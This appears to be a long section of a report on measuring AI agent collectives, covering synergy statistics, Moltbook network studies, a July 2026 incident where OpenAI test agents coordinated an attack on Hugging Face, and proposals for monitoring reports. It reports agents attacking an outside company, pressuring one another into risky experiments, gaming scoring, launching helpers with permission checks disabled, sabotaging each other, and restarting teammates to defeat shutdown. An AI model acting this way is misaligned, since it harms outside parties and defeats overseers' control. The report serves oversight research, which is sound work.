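This rule can find synergy between unconnected agents. Suppose two such agents each choose high or low at random and repeat their choice in the next round. Each agent's current choice reveals 1 bit about the pair's next choices, and together they reveal 2 bits. The natural description is 1 bit of unique information from each agent, but the rule counts 1 bit as redundant and 1 bit as synergy, leaving no unique information. Riedl used this rule to check the main analysis, whose own rule gives the same result here. Shuffled comparisons therefore have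 to preserve each agent's habits, or simple repetition could be mistaken for coordination. Riedl and Rosas recommend first testing any analysis on small examples with known answers.

A better rule may not solve every problem. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three desirable properties cannot all hold at once: no amount of information is negative, relabelling the data without losing information does not change the results, and information about two targets adds up in the usual way. Some of the measures in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) allow negative amounts in order to keep other properties.

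The full calculation is also impractical for six or more sources. For larger groups, analysts often use *O-information*, which measures the balance between redundancy and synergy:

Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + Σ [H(X_j) − H(all except X_j)]

Here n is the number of agents and H is entropy. Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. Three agents that always make the same random choice between two options score +1, and three agents related like A, B and Y in the last row of the table score −1. A group of six made up of one trio of each kind scores 0, the same as six unrelated agents. Total correlation distinguishes the two groups (3 bits versus 0 bits), which is why Riedl and Rosas advise reporting the overall strength of dependence alongside the balance, but neither number shows which agents belong to which trio.

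A negative score may not be remarkable either. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) generated random systems and found that synergy dominated almost all of the larger ones. They had to generate more than 1,000 random Gaussian systems with eight variables to find one in which redundancy dominated. Models based only on pairs underestimated synergy even when they reproduced the averages and pairwise relationships almost perfectly. Liardi and colleagues do not know whether real systems are as synergistic as random ones, but an analyst should at least compare a group's score with those of random systems of the same size.

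The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In one check, Riedl sorted the agents' guesses into three levels instead of two and removed steady trends. The plain and persona groups showed significant synergy, but the theory of mind groups did not (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead compared the groups with simulated agents that followed the feedback without coordinating, only the theory of mind groups had a significant result (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second comparison stricter and more relevant.

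A single group is also harder to judge than a large collection of groups. Another of Riedl's tests measured whether the group's error predicted its own future better than the agents' separate guesses did. The combined evidence from 600 groups was highly significant, but only about 3.5 percent of groups passed individually at the 5 percent level, no more than chance would produce. The test also subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it, so a well-aligned group can score below zero even when it has synergy.

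Synergy, like mutual information, does not prove that agents interact directly. *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (2026) proves that a shared, randomly changing environment can create synergy between units that don't interact. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) adds that, at least in the Gaussian case, the environment's effect on the units must change over time. Riedl's ten agents also shared an environment, since they all received the same "too high" or "too low" feedback after each round. That feedback depended on the total of their guesses, so they could influence one another through it.

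## Moltbook: activity totals and a small core of agents

Riedl's agents all played one game with prompts written by one researcher, whereas on Moltbook thousands of people released their own agents into a public forum. The site opened in late January 2026 as a close copy of Reddit, where users post, comment and vote in topic-based communities. Only AI agents were supposed to take part, while people watched. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that operates an agent on its owner's computer. An owner directed the agent to a file of instructions for joining. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent then checked the site on a schedule and posted without a person approving each action.

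### Millions of accounts and 17,000 owners

Moltbook advertised its number of registered agents, which passed 1.5 million within days. The cloud security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and its report *Hacking Moltbook* counted only 17,000 human owners behind those agents. That is an average of 88 agents each, but the average does not show how the agents were distributed. It would be the same if one owner had registered 1,483,001 agents and the other 16,999 had registered one each. Such extremes were possible because a simple loop could register millions of agents. People could also post while posing as agents. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that the site could not distinguish an AI agent from a person with a script. The site has since patched the security flaws, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social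 network for AI agents* (2026).

Most registered agents showed no visible activity. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found about 185,000 active agents. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*, the site claimed 2.8 million agents by March, and owners had verified just under 200,000 of them through their X accounts.

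Meta agreed to buy Moltbook that month, and the founders were to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Most of the network studies cover the site's first two weeks, before the sale.

### How a few agents produced most of the activity

The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone contributes the same amount, to nearly 1, when one member contributes everything. It equals one minus the equality score that Perolat and colleagues used for their orchard. Goyal and colleagues calculated it for five communities that had the same names on Moltbook and Reddit: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and "offmychest", for personal confessions. From 27 January to 9 February, 5,042 agents and 81,083 Reddit authors wrote in them. The Gini coefficient was 0.84 on Moltbook and 0.47 on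 Reddit. The most active 1 percent of writers produced 47.7 percent of the texts on Moltbook and 13.5 percent on Reddit. One agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments in the two weeks, or about one every five minutes.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports almost the same Gini coefficient, 0.839, among 6,159 active agents across the whole site in its first 3.5 days. Only 486 of the site's 4,532 listed communities contained any posts. Ten communities held 85.1 percent of all posts, and "general" alone held 67.8 percent.

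These coefficients leave out agents that never posted or commented. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.861 for the combined posts and comments of 15,083 active accounts between 28 January and 8 February. If the rest of the 1.5 million registered accounts were silent, including them would raise the figure to 0.999. A Gini coefficient is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst says which accounts count as members.

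Replies were concentrated too. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) maps who replied to whom among 17,417 agents in a snapshot from 2 February. The top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Hou and Ji compared the network with a null model, in which they rewired the links at random but kept each agent's number of incoming and outgoing links. The real network was more strongly divided into communities than the rewired ones, so unequal popularity alone does not explain its subgroups.

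The huge "general" community made some subgroups hard to see. Price and colleagues linked any two agents that had posted in the same community, which connected about 62 percent of all possible pairs. When they removed every community with more than 100 members, 804 agents remained, in 99 distinct groups. They separately analyzed the 100 best-connected agents, giving less weight to links from large communities, and found a tight group of 14 accounts that all promoted a cryptocurrency called Nano.

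In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the network's dense centre using data on 22,021 agents up to 4 February. A *k-core* is the largest set of agents in which each has at least k links to others in the set. The highest k for which such a set existed was 49, and that set contained 140 agents, or 0.6 percent of the network.

Unlike a Gini coefficient, a k-core identifies which agents belong to it. But very active agents can form a dense core even if they choose whom to answer at random, so the figure of 140 should be compared with a null model like Hou and Ji's. Agents can also enter the core by commenting on many of its members, even if those members never respond. Two of the core agents that Li, Ma and colleagues name, FinallyOffline and Editor-in-Chief, were prolific commenters of this kind.

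The samples also differ too much for close comparison. Li, Ma and colleagues had 122,438 posts up to 4 February, while Price and colleagues had 20,040 up to 8 February.

### How shared members make communities sound alike

On Moltbook, 33.8 percent of the agents in Goyal and colleagues' sample wrote in two or more of the five communities, compared with 0.5 percent of authors on Reddit. Reddit's larger population does not explain the gap, because the figure was only 2.35 percent among 5,042 of its most active authors. However, the five communities made up a larger part of early Moltbook than of Reddit, which may explain some of the gap.

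The overlap between communities also depends on whether posts or comments are counted. Across all of Moltbook's communities, Price and colleagues found that 11.7 percent of agents that wrote posts did so in more than one community, compared with 37 percent of agents that wrote comments.

This overlap could explain why Moltbook's communities sounded alike. Goyal and colleagues trained a program to guess from a text's words which of the five communities it came from. The program was right 60.3 percent of the time on Moltbook and 74.1 percent on Reddit. Agents in different Moltbook communities might have converged on similar language, or the same agents might have written in several communities in their usual style.

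Suppose two communities have 100 texts each. In each community, specialists write 60 texts in the vocabulary of its topic, and generalists who belong to both communities write the other 40 in the same style everywhere. A program that sorts the texts by community gets all the specialists' texts right but only half the generalists' texts, so its accuracy is 80 percent. Removing the generalists' texts raises its accuracy to 100 percent, even though nobody's writing has changed. If the specialists in the two communities had come to write alike, removing the generalists' texts would not make the communities easy to tell apart.

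Goyal and colleagues ran this test by removing every agent that had written in more than one of the five communities. That left 3,338 of the 5,042.

| Measure | Moltbook, all authors | Moltbook, single-community authors | Reddit, all authors | Reddit, single-community authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts placed in the right community | 60.3% | 80.2% | 74.1% | 73.5% |
| Overlap in distinctive words | 0.340 | 0.194 | 0.221 | 0.253 |

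The second row compares lists of each community's 200 most distinctive words. The overlap is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A value of 0.340 means two communities share about 101 of their 200 words, and 0.194 means they share about 65.

With the shared authors removed, Moltbook's communities were easier to tell apart than Reddit's. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the apparent similarity came mainly from shared authorship, not from anything inherent in how agents write. They call the evidence correlational because agents that wrote in several communities may also have differed from other agents in their models or prompts.

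The program may also have learned to recognise agents instead of topics. In another test, a similar program picked the correct author of a text from 50 candidates 89.6 percent of the time on Moltbook and 45.8 percent of the time on Reddit. When each agent writes in only one community, recognising the agent is enough to identify the community. Testing the program only on agents absent from its training data would show how much this matters.

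The overlap also means that a partition would misrepresent the third of these agents that wrote in more than one community.

### Whether active agents lead the others

Price and colleagues conclude that Moltbook became stratified within 12 days, and Li, Ma and colleagues describe a rigid hierarchy. But Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found no lasting leaders. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

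| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written | Gini 0.601 | Price and colleagues |
| Comments written | Gini 0.926 | Price and colleagues |
| Upvotes received | Gini 0.992 | Price and colleagues |
| Top-ranked agents each day | Different agents on different days | Li, Li and Zhou |
| Effect of votes on an agent's later posts | None measurable | Li, Li and Zhou |
| Effect of commenting on the commenter's later posts | None measurable | Li, Li and Zhou |

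The agents that wrote the most were often not the ones that attracted attention. Price and colleagues scored each agent as a *hub*, which comments on many sought-after authors, and as an *authority*, which attracts comments from hubs. The top 20 hubs and the top 20 authorities had no agents in common. *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 11,874 agents over 30 days, adds a third role for agents that connect others with no direct link to each other. The top 1 percent of agents accounted for 29 percent of engagement but held 46 to 65 percent of these connecting positions, depending on how the researchers drew the network.

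Agents that posted early received far more attention. In Price and colleagues' data, the first quarter of agents to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter received 1.9. The medians were much closer, at 21 and 1. Early agents had more days to collect votes and less competition, and the site may have promoted some of them. The gap is therefore weak evidence that early attention led to more attention later.

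Li, Li and Zhou ranked agents separately for each day to see whether the same agents stayed on top. They used PageRank, which gives an agent a high score when other high-scoring agents comment on it. The top ten agents' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days, and the leading agents kept changing.

Price and colleagues and Li, Ma and colleagues instead calculated PageRank from all their days combined, and both ranked an agent called eudaemon_0 first. Combining days can make a brief success look lasting. For example, if one agent receives 1,000 comments on Monday and none afterwards, and another receives 300 on each of the next three days, the first agent still has the most comments in the combined data on Thursday.

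Li, Li and Zhou's daily method may exaggerate turnover, however, because a small shift in one score can change which agents count as leaders. The method ranks agents by score and counts those above the largest gap as leaders. The five highest scores in Li, Ma and colleagues' data were 0.0133, 0.0105, 0.0102, 0.0070 and 0.0064. The largest gap comes after the third score, so there are three leaders. If the top score were 0.0138, the largest gap would come after the first, and there would be only one.

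The last two rows of the table come closest to testing for hierarchy as unequal influence. In the first test, Li, Li and Zhou took each agent's posts in blocks of ten and checked whether the next block was closer in meaning to the highest-voted posts than to the lowest-voted ones. It was no closer than when they shuffled the votes at random. In the second, they compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. The agent's later posts did not shift toward that post any more than toward random posts from the same day.

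These results make it unlikely that most agents adapted to one another, but the overall distribution could hide a small subgroup that did. The tests also covered only the content and wording of posts, so they could miss an agent that persuaded others to buy a token or run a file without changing what those agents wrote about.

### Concentration among identical agents

Differences between owners, models and prompts could explain why some Moltbook agents were so much more active than others. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, removed these differences by giving every agent the same model, prompt and tools. Groups of 8 to 512 agents worked on reasoning, coding and planning tasks, and the researchers recorded each *claim*, or intermediate result, along with the earlier claims it built on. They measured concentration within each *cascade*, the set of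 claims that trace back to the same starting claim:

S_k = (claims by the k most productive agents) / (all claims in the cascade)

If ten agents produce 100 claims and the two most productive make 60 of them, S₂ is 0.6. Venkatesh and Cui report that a small subset of agents did a disproportionate share of the work, especially in larger groups. They attribute this to reinforcement, in which claims that drew early responses tended to draw more. Larger groups also produced more branches of reasoning but didn't combine them at the same rate. A rule that prompted agents to merge claims when branching got too far ahead of merging improved their task success.

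Venkatesh and Cui call the most productive agents "intellectual elites", but S_k is the number of claims an agent made and doesn't measure whether those claims changed what others concluded. Some groups were also designed with a central agent, as in a star-shaped network, where messages pass through one agent. The experiment shows that activity can become concentrated among agents with the same model and instructions, but not how much of Moltbook's concentration arose this way.

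### Human prompts, scripts and multiple accounts

Owners shaped what their agents did on Moltbook, typically through a file that set an agent's identity, interests and style. Goyal and colleagues cite research that found that only a minority of active agents were genuinely autonomous, and Hou and Ji recommend treating the site as a hybrid of people and AI. An agent's heavy posting may therefore reflect its owner's settings. A fixed persona could also explain why agents did not respond to votes. If so, Li, Li and Zhou's results may reflect how owners set up their agents more than how agents behave in groups.

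Much of the posting was repetitive, and activity totals count each copy as a new contribution. Holtz found that 34.1 percent of messages were exact duplicates and seven templates accounted for 16.1 percent of all messages. One of these templates, an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, appeared 2,050 times.

Scripts may have inflated votes as well. One post in Price and colleagues' data had 886,840 upvotes, about 59 times the number of active accounts they observed. Agents that never posted could still vote, and the site's public data did not identify voters, so the researchers could not check where the votes came from. Without the top 1 percent of accounts, the Gini coefficient for upvotes falls from 0.992 to 0.786, so upvotes are still distributed very unequally among the remaining accounts.

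Multiple accounts can have the opposite effect and hide concentration. If one person runs 88 agents and each posts once, the Gini coefficient for those accounts is 0, even though one person controls them all. The 14 accounts that promoted Nano could have had anywhere from one to 14 owners. Finding out would require ownership records, which Wiz could see only because the site had left its database open.

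## The Hugging Face incident: coordinators and teams among 1,200 agents

Researchers who studied Moltbook could see what agents posted but could rarely tell why. An incident in July 2026 left a fuller record. During a test at OpenAI, AI agents communicated with one another, although the company had meant to keep them isolated, and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later gave three outside researchers the agents' messages and transcripts of their actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents were organised. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

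About 1,200 agents used a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The incident shows what totals would have left out, but it is not an example of an aggregate score failing in practice, because there is no evidence that a group score misled anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about an earlier message board or see the significance of the agents' communication.

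Even the totals depend on what an observer counts. Of the board's roughly 1.2 million entries, 87 percent were fragments of files that agents had split up to post. These fragments made up only about 6,000 files, less than a tenth of the messages and files sent. Most of the rest were information, ideas, questions and requests. Only about 5 percent of the messages that the investigators could classify were mainly for coordination, such as claiming a task or asking others to wait.

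### Teams and workstreams

The smallest subgroups were teams of agents with identical tasks. OpenAI had given some tasks to several agents, and some of these agents found their duplicates on the board and worked together. In larger workstreams, dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks worked on problems they had in common. During the attack, agents often specialised in "lanes", and a few agents assigned others to these lanes.

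The agents shared a difficulty before anyone gave them assignments. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

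The teams and workstreams count as coalitions by definition because their members read one another's messages and changed their work in response. This is much stronger evidence of coalitions than the matching branch names in Anthropic's experiment.

### How far one coordinator's assignments reached

About ten hours after one agent started the board, another agent with the same task joined. The newcomer had a much larger budget for its run, so the founder gave it notes on the work so far. Nobody appointed a leader, but the newcomer became a key coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments during its active periods.

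This is a large share for such a big group, since an equal share would have been 1 percent even if only 100 agents had been active. Dominant leaders seem to be rare in smaller groups too. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) examined teams of agents that shared a forum and had no assigned roles. Agents gave at least eight instructions to named teammates in 149 runs, and one agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of these. In one of the five, the leader wrote 31 of its five-agent team's 56 instructions, and the team's score ranked fourth among ten teams of that size.

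An agent's share of assignments can understate its reach, because the agents that receive its assignments may delegate work to others. An *assignment tree* records this delegation by linking each assignment to the one it came from. Suppose 100 agents exchange 100 assignments, and a coordinator sends ten of them, each to a different agent. The coordinator's share is 10 percent whether or not the recipients delegate, but its assignments reach 30 agents instead of ten if each recipient passes work to two more.

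In the real case, 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is so small, the true proportion could plausibly be between about 17 and 48 percent.

An agent that received an assignment might have done the same work without it. Many agents were already working on the same projects before the coordinator began to organise them. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in how the test was scored and 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully, but the results suggest that a common aim drew more agents into the attack than direct orders did.

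The coordinator also became less important. It sent about 20 percent of assignments on 9 July but only about 5 percent by 11 July, as it became less active and others took over. These figures are uncertain because they combine two ways of identifying assignments. Messages peaked on 11 July, so a chart of total activity would have shown the group growing but not the change in leadership.

Wijk and colleagues found that the coordinator was not one of the main coordinators of the attack, although it sent some assignments related to the attack. They trace the first steps towards the attack to the board's founder. Policy Tensor (2026) gives the coordinator too much credit in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, which describes the group as a "Big Man polity" that the coordinator led from the time it began dividing up the work.

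Conversely, an agent can be named leader but show little sign of the role. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) tested coding teams in which a prompt named one agent as coordinator. The researchers mapped who messaged whom and kept only the channels that carried an unusually large share of an agent's messages. In teams of eight, this left none of 1,170 channels on one task and two of 1,077 on another, so no agent had become a hub. An overseer who relied on the assigned roles would have expected a leader, but the messages did not show one.

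### Recruits that put their own tasks at risk

Some experiments could help the group but might cause the agent that ran them to fail its own task. In many cases, the coordinator assigned a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take part.

Recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already lost its chance of a good score and that the results could help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent's reasoning suggests it went ahead, but the investigators did not confirm this. Another agent had proposed one type of experiment and prepared to run it on itself, but decided the risk to its own task was too great.

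An average success rate would count a recruit's failure like any other. It would not show that the agent had failed while gathering information for others, or that another agent had asked it to take the risk. Like the agent that ate lemons in Checkers, a recruit could score poorly as an individual because of what it did for the group.

### Whether the agents split into factions

Wijk and colleagues report that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. The agents did not divide into one faction that supported the attack and another that opposed it. The count includes only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of those that joined may have taken part only briefly.

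Participation was so uniform that who joined reveals little about how the group was organised. If 90 percent of agents join, each agent's choice has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so any two agents' choices can share at most 0.47 bits of mutual information. But a few agents assigned work to many others, so influence was far from uniform.

The participation rate also depends on which agents an analyst counts. The 700 attackers were about 58 percent of the agents that used the board, but at most 3.5 percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Agents that found the board and kept using it may have been unusually willing to cooperate, so the 90 percent figure does not show what a typical agent would have done.

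A few agents hesitated or declined. Wijk and colleagues describe one that decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another limited its participation on ethical grounds but continued with other parts of the attack. A third asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulative. The agent that vetoed it probably took part in the attack. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes a refusal reported by OpenAI, in which an agent called the activity it saw on the board "clearly unethical".

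There is no evidence that the objectors worked together, so their objections do not amount to a faction. The investigators also found that between three and six agents considered alerting people, but none did. The investigators do not give a total for refusals, so it is unclear how many of the agents that stayed out did so on principle. Others may have been busy with their own tasks or stopped running.

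Most of the disagreements between agents that the investigators describe were about procedure. Agents developed commands for pausing work, claiming it and vetoing proposals, but did not always follow them. One agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. In another case, an agent asked everyone to wait, then complained that someone had changed shared work anyway. These messages show conflicts between agents with similar goals, which would not show up in a participation rate.

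### What happened when the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once. By early that day, all 11 agents that an AI classifier had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped running. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget at that time.

Activity related to the attack then fell sharply. Many other agents had stopped at the same time as the coordinators, leaving fewer to do the work, and the investigators also point out that the attack had not produced the information the agents were looking for. The drop therefore does not show that the group depended on its coordinators. Another agent became an important coordinator on 13 July, so losing the earlier ones did not end coordination.

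A controlled simulation could separate these explanations by stopping the coordinators in some runs and the same number of randomly chosen agents in others. If stopping the coordinators reduced activity much more, that would be evidence that their roles mattered.

### How the investigators traced influence

The investigators combined the board's entries with about 1,300 transcripts. They used text patterns to separate messages from file fragments and sort them by type. An AI classifier read each section of every transcript and selected up to five important messages the agent had written and ten it had read. The investigators then matched messages written by one agent with messages read by another to see who had received an idea or assignment and what the recipient did next.

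Agents' transcripts can distinguish copying from independent invention, which is hard to do from time lags alone, as the pigeon studies showed. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one too. The second agent's transcript describes a problem with the crowded board and a plan to introduce a new convention, so the investigators believe it invented the mailbox independently, even though the order suggests copying. A later transcript shows an agent inspecting someone else's mailbox and then copying the pattern, which is much better evidence of influence than timing.

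Other researchers infer influence from changes in wording. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) compares how people and AI agents describe abstract shapes over repeated interactions. If B's description moves towards A's, the method counts this as influence from A to B. It then uses PageRank to combine the results for all pairs. This can work without explicit assignments, but similar wording could have another cause. In groups where at least half the members were AI agents, a few agents had unusually high scores, which the researchers say may be due to chance.

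To check how complete their transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action for 93 and identified the likely agent for six more. They estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of it. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95 percent of the agents' communication through the same system; a small amount took place elsewhere.

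The investigators initially missed the coordinator because they lacked many of the transcripts. On their first two visits to OpenAI, they had at most about 285, which covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. They thought that "PHASEONE", the first part of the coordinator's name, referred to a phase of a project. They realised that it was an agent only on the third visit, when they had a much fuller set of transcripts.

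The message labels are less reliable than the coverage figures. The AI classifier divided the work into 56 categories, but it confused some so often that the investigators merged them. It collected about 110,000 important messages, more than the estimated total for the whole board, probably because it included duplicates and messages that agents had tried but failed to post.

The investigators also estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its readers did. They squared these scores and found that a small share of messages accounted for much of the total. Squaring exaggerates this concentration. If one message scores 5 and nine score 1, the first has 36 percent of the total before squaring and 74 percent afterwards. It is plausible that some messages mattered much more than others, but the size of the difference depends partly on the formula.

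Most of this analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators spent about $400,000 in computing credits on it over six days and could check only part of the results by hand. They found errors and warn that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The messages themselves are good evidence that assignments and teams existed, but the percentages should be treated as estimates.

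### Whether the agents formed a tribe

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Michael Morris (2026), who studies how groups form shared norms and trust, argues that the agents behaved like a tribe. Members of a tribe, he writes, share norms, make sacrifices for the group and build lasting institutions, whereas members of a swarm mainly respond to their neighbours.

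The report supports parts of this comparison. Agents followed shared rules, took risks for one another and passed on what they had learned. The founder's notes to the coordinator are a clear example. Agents that found the board after 13 July also adopted some of its conventions. A model in which agents only copied their neighbours would miss much of this organisation.

But some of the evidence is weaker than the word "tribe" suggests. Many recruits thought their own tasks were already lost, so they had less to sacrifice. Morris also cites the agents' identity-verification system as an institution, but by the end of 13 July only 19 of the 1,200 agents had posted the keys needed to use it, and they had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

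Morris writes that these behaviours emerged spontaneously, in the same steps as in human evolution. However, OpenAI had trained the main model to persist at difficult tasks and collaborate with other agents, and it found that agents had sometimes learned to use improvised communication channels during training. The particular teams and leaders formed on the board, but the agents probably already tended to cooperate. About 95 percent of them ran on this model, which may also have given them the common knowledge to understand one another's terse messages so quickly. Human tribes have to build up much of that knowledge through contact.

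## What a monitoring report on an agent collective should contain

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident reconstructed the agents' teams and coordinators after the attack. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for the tests that led to the attack. Even with monitoring on, someone would have had to decide what it should report about the 1,200 agents.

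### What developers publish about groups

AI developers publish many of their test results in *system cards*, documents released with a new model. Anderson found almost no tests of groups of agents in them. The exceptions were some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI-run businesses compete.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both list multi-agent tests under capabilities, not under safety or alignment. For the second card, published in September, Anthropic gave 166 programming tasks to a single agent, to a team of five equal agents, and to a lead agent that could create helpers. The team of five reached a score of 0.6 in half the time the single agent needed, and the lead agent with helpers had the highest final score, but both arrangements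 cost more than the single agent.

The card compares the arrangements by score, total text processed, total cost and time taken. None of these measures shows whether five agents shared the work or one did nearly all of it. Anthropic probably has the data to find out. To calculate the time taken, it adjusted each agent's clock whenever the agent exchanged messages with another, so it must have recorded which agents interacted.

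The alignment chapter reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety checks and, very rarely, launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single responses by the model). In 10 million completions, that could mean up to 1,000 cases, either scattered across many users or all from one group of agents. The rate also depends on the unit counted. In the card's multi-agent tests, a second model stepped in for Fable 5.1 in 72 percent of runs but in fewer than 1 percent of turns.

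Practice may be changing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November card and puts part of its alignment chapter under the heading "The Anti-Swarm". But companies that build products on these models often disclose little even about single agents. According to *Study: Only 4 of 30 Leading AI Agents Publish Agent-Specific Safety Documents* (2026), only four of the 13 most autonomous products had published any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

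Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. This count is more useful than an average behaviour score because it shows how many runs went wrong, and Anthropic could then examine all nine. But the count does not show links between runs. Anderson reports that agents in different runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

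### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Anderson argues that many safety properties do not *compose*, meaning that a group may lack a property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has. In 2025, for example, a hacking group used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to other copies of Claude. Someone checking any one subtask could find nothing wrong, because the harm came from combining them.

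The same can happen with *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group. Suppose each of five agents shuts down when told to, but also restarts any teammate that stops. An operator who shuts them down one at a time will never get all five to stay off, even though every agent obeys.

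Hammond and colleagues had already raised this concern in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They thought a collective might acquire dangerous goals or abilities that, in words Anderson quotes, "cannot be ascribed to any individual". If so, developers need to test and report on groups as well as individual models.

Agents that do well when tested alone do not always do well in groups either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. All four agents received the same facts favouring the wrong option, while the facts that pointed to the right one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85 percent of 400 trials, and groups of the other models tested in only 17 to 36 percent.

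Groups of similar agents can also fail all at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1 percent chance of misbehaving each day. If their failures are independent, about one agent misbehaves per day, and ten almost never misbehave on the same day. If a shared trigger causes all the failures, no agents misbehave on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 misbehave on the remaining day. The average is one agent per day in both cases. Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate such correlated failures, and recommends monitoring a group with a different model from those in it, ideally one from another family.

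The argument does not show that groups are always less safe than their members. Anderson says it is unclear how strongly misbehaviour spread among OpenAI's agents, because those that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to convert the same software to a different programming language, without knowing about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. A report that gave only the share of conflicts settled would not distinguish truces from conflicts ended by force.

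### Seven items to report

The table lists what a short monitoring report could contain. Researchers have already proposed or used parts of the list, but the full list and its use for routine monitoring of AI agents are inferred from the cases.

| Item | Basis |
|---|---|
| Aggregate score and its distribution | Published: Volkening recommends using several scores, and Peel and colleagues map local values |
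| Order within and between subgroups | Published: Colombo and colleagues define fragmentation by comparing order in the whole group with order in its modules |
| Membership list, with its stability and a null-model comparison | Lists and null models are published; reporting stability is inferred |
| Size and behaviour of the smallest subgroup | Inferred from the 95-to-5 group and the Nano accounts on Moltbook |
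| Directed influence and its concentration | Methods are published; routine reporting is inferred |
| Changes over time | Inferred from shifting leaders and memberships |
| Channels and agents not observed | Published practice in incident reports and network studies |

The report should give the distribution of individual results alongside the aggregate score. A histogram is often enough. Any total should come with a figure to compare it with. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sent 2.4 million requests to a shared job queue, which accepted 117. Judged by the number of requests alone, the group would seem busy and productive.

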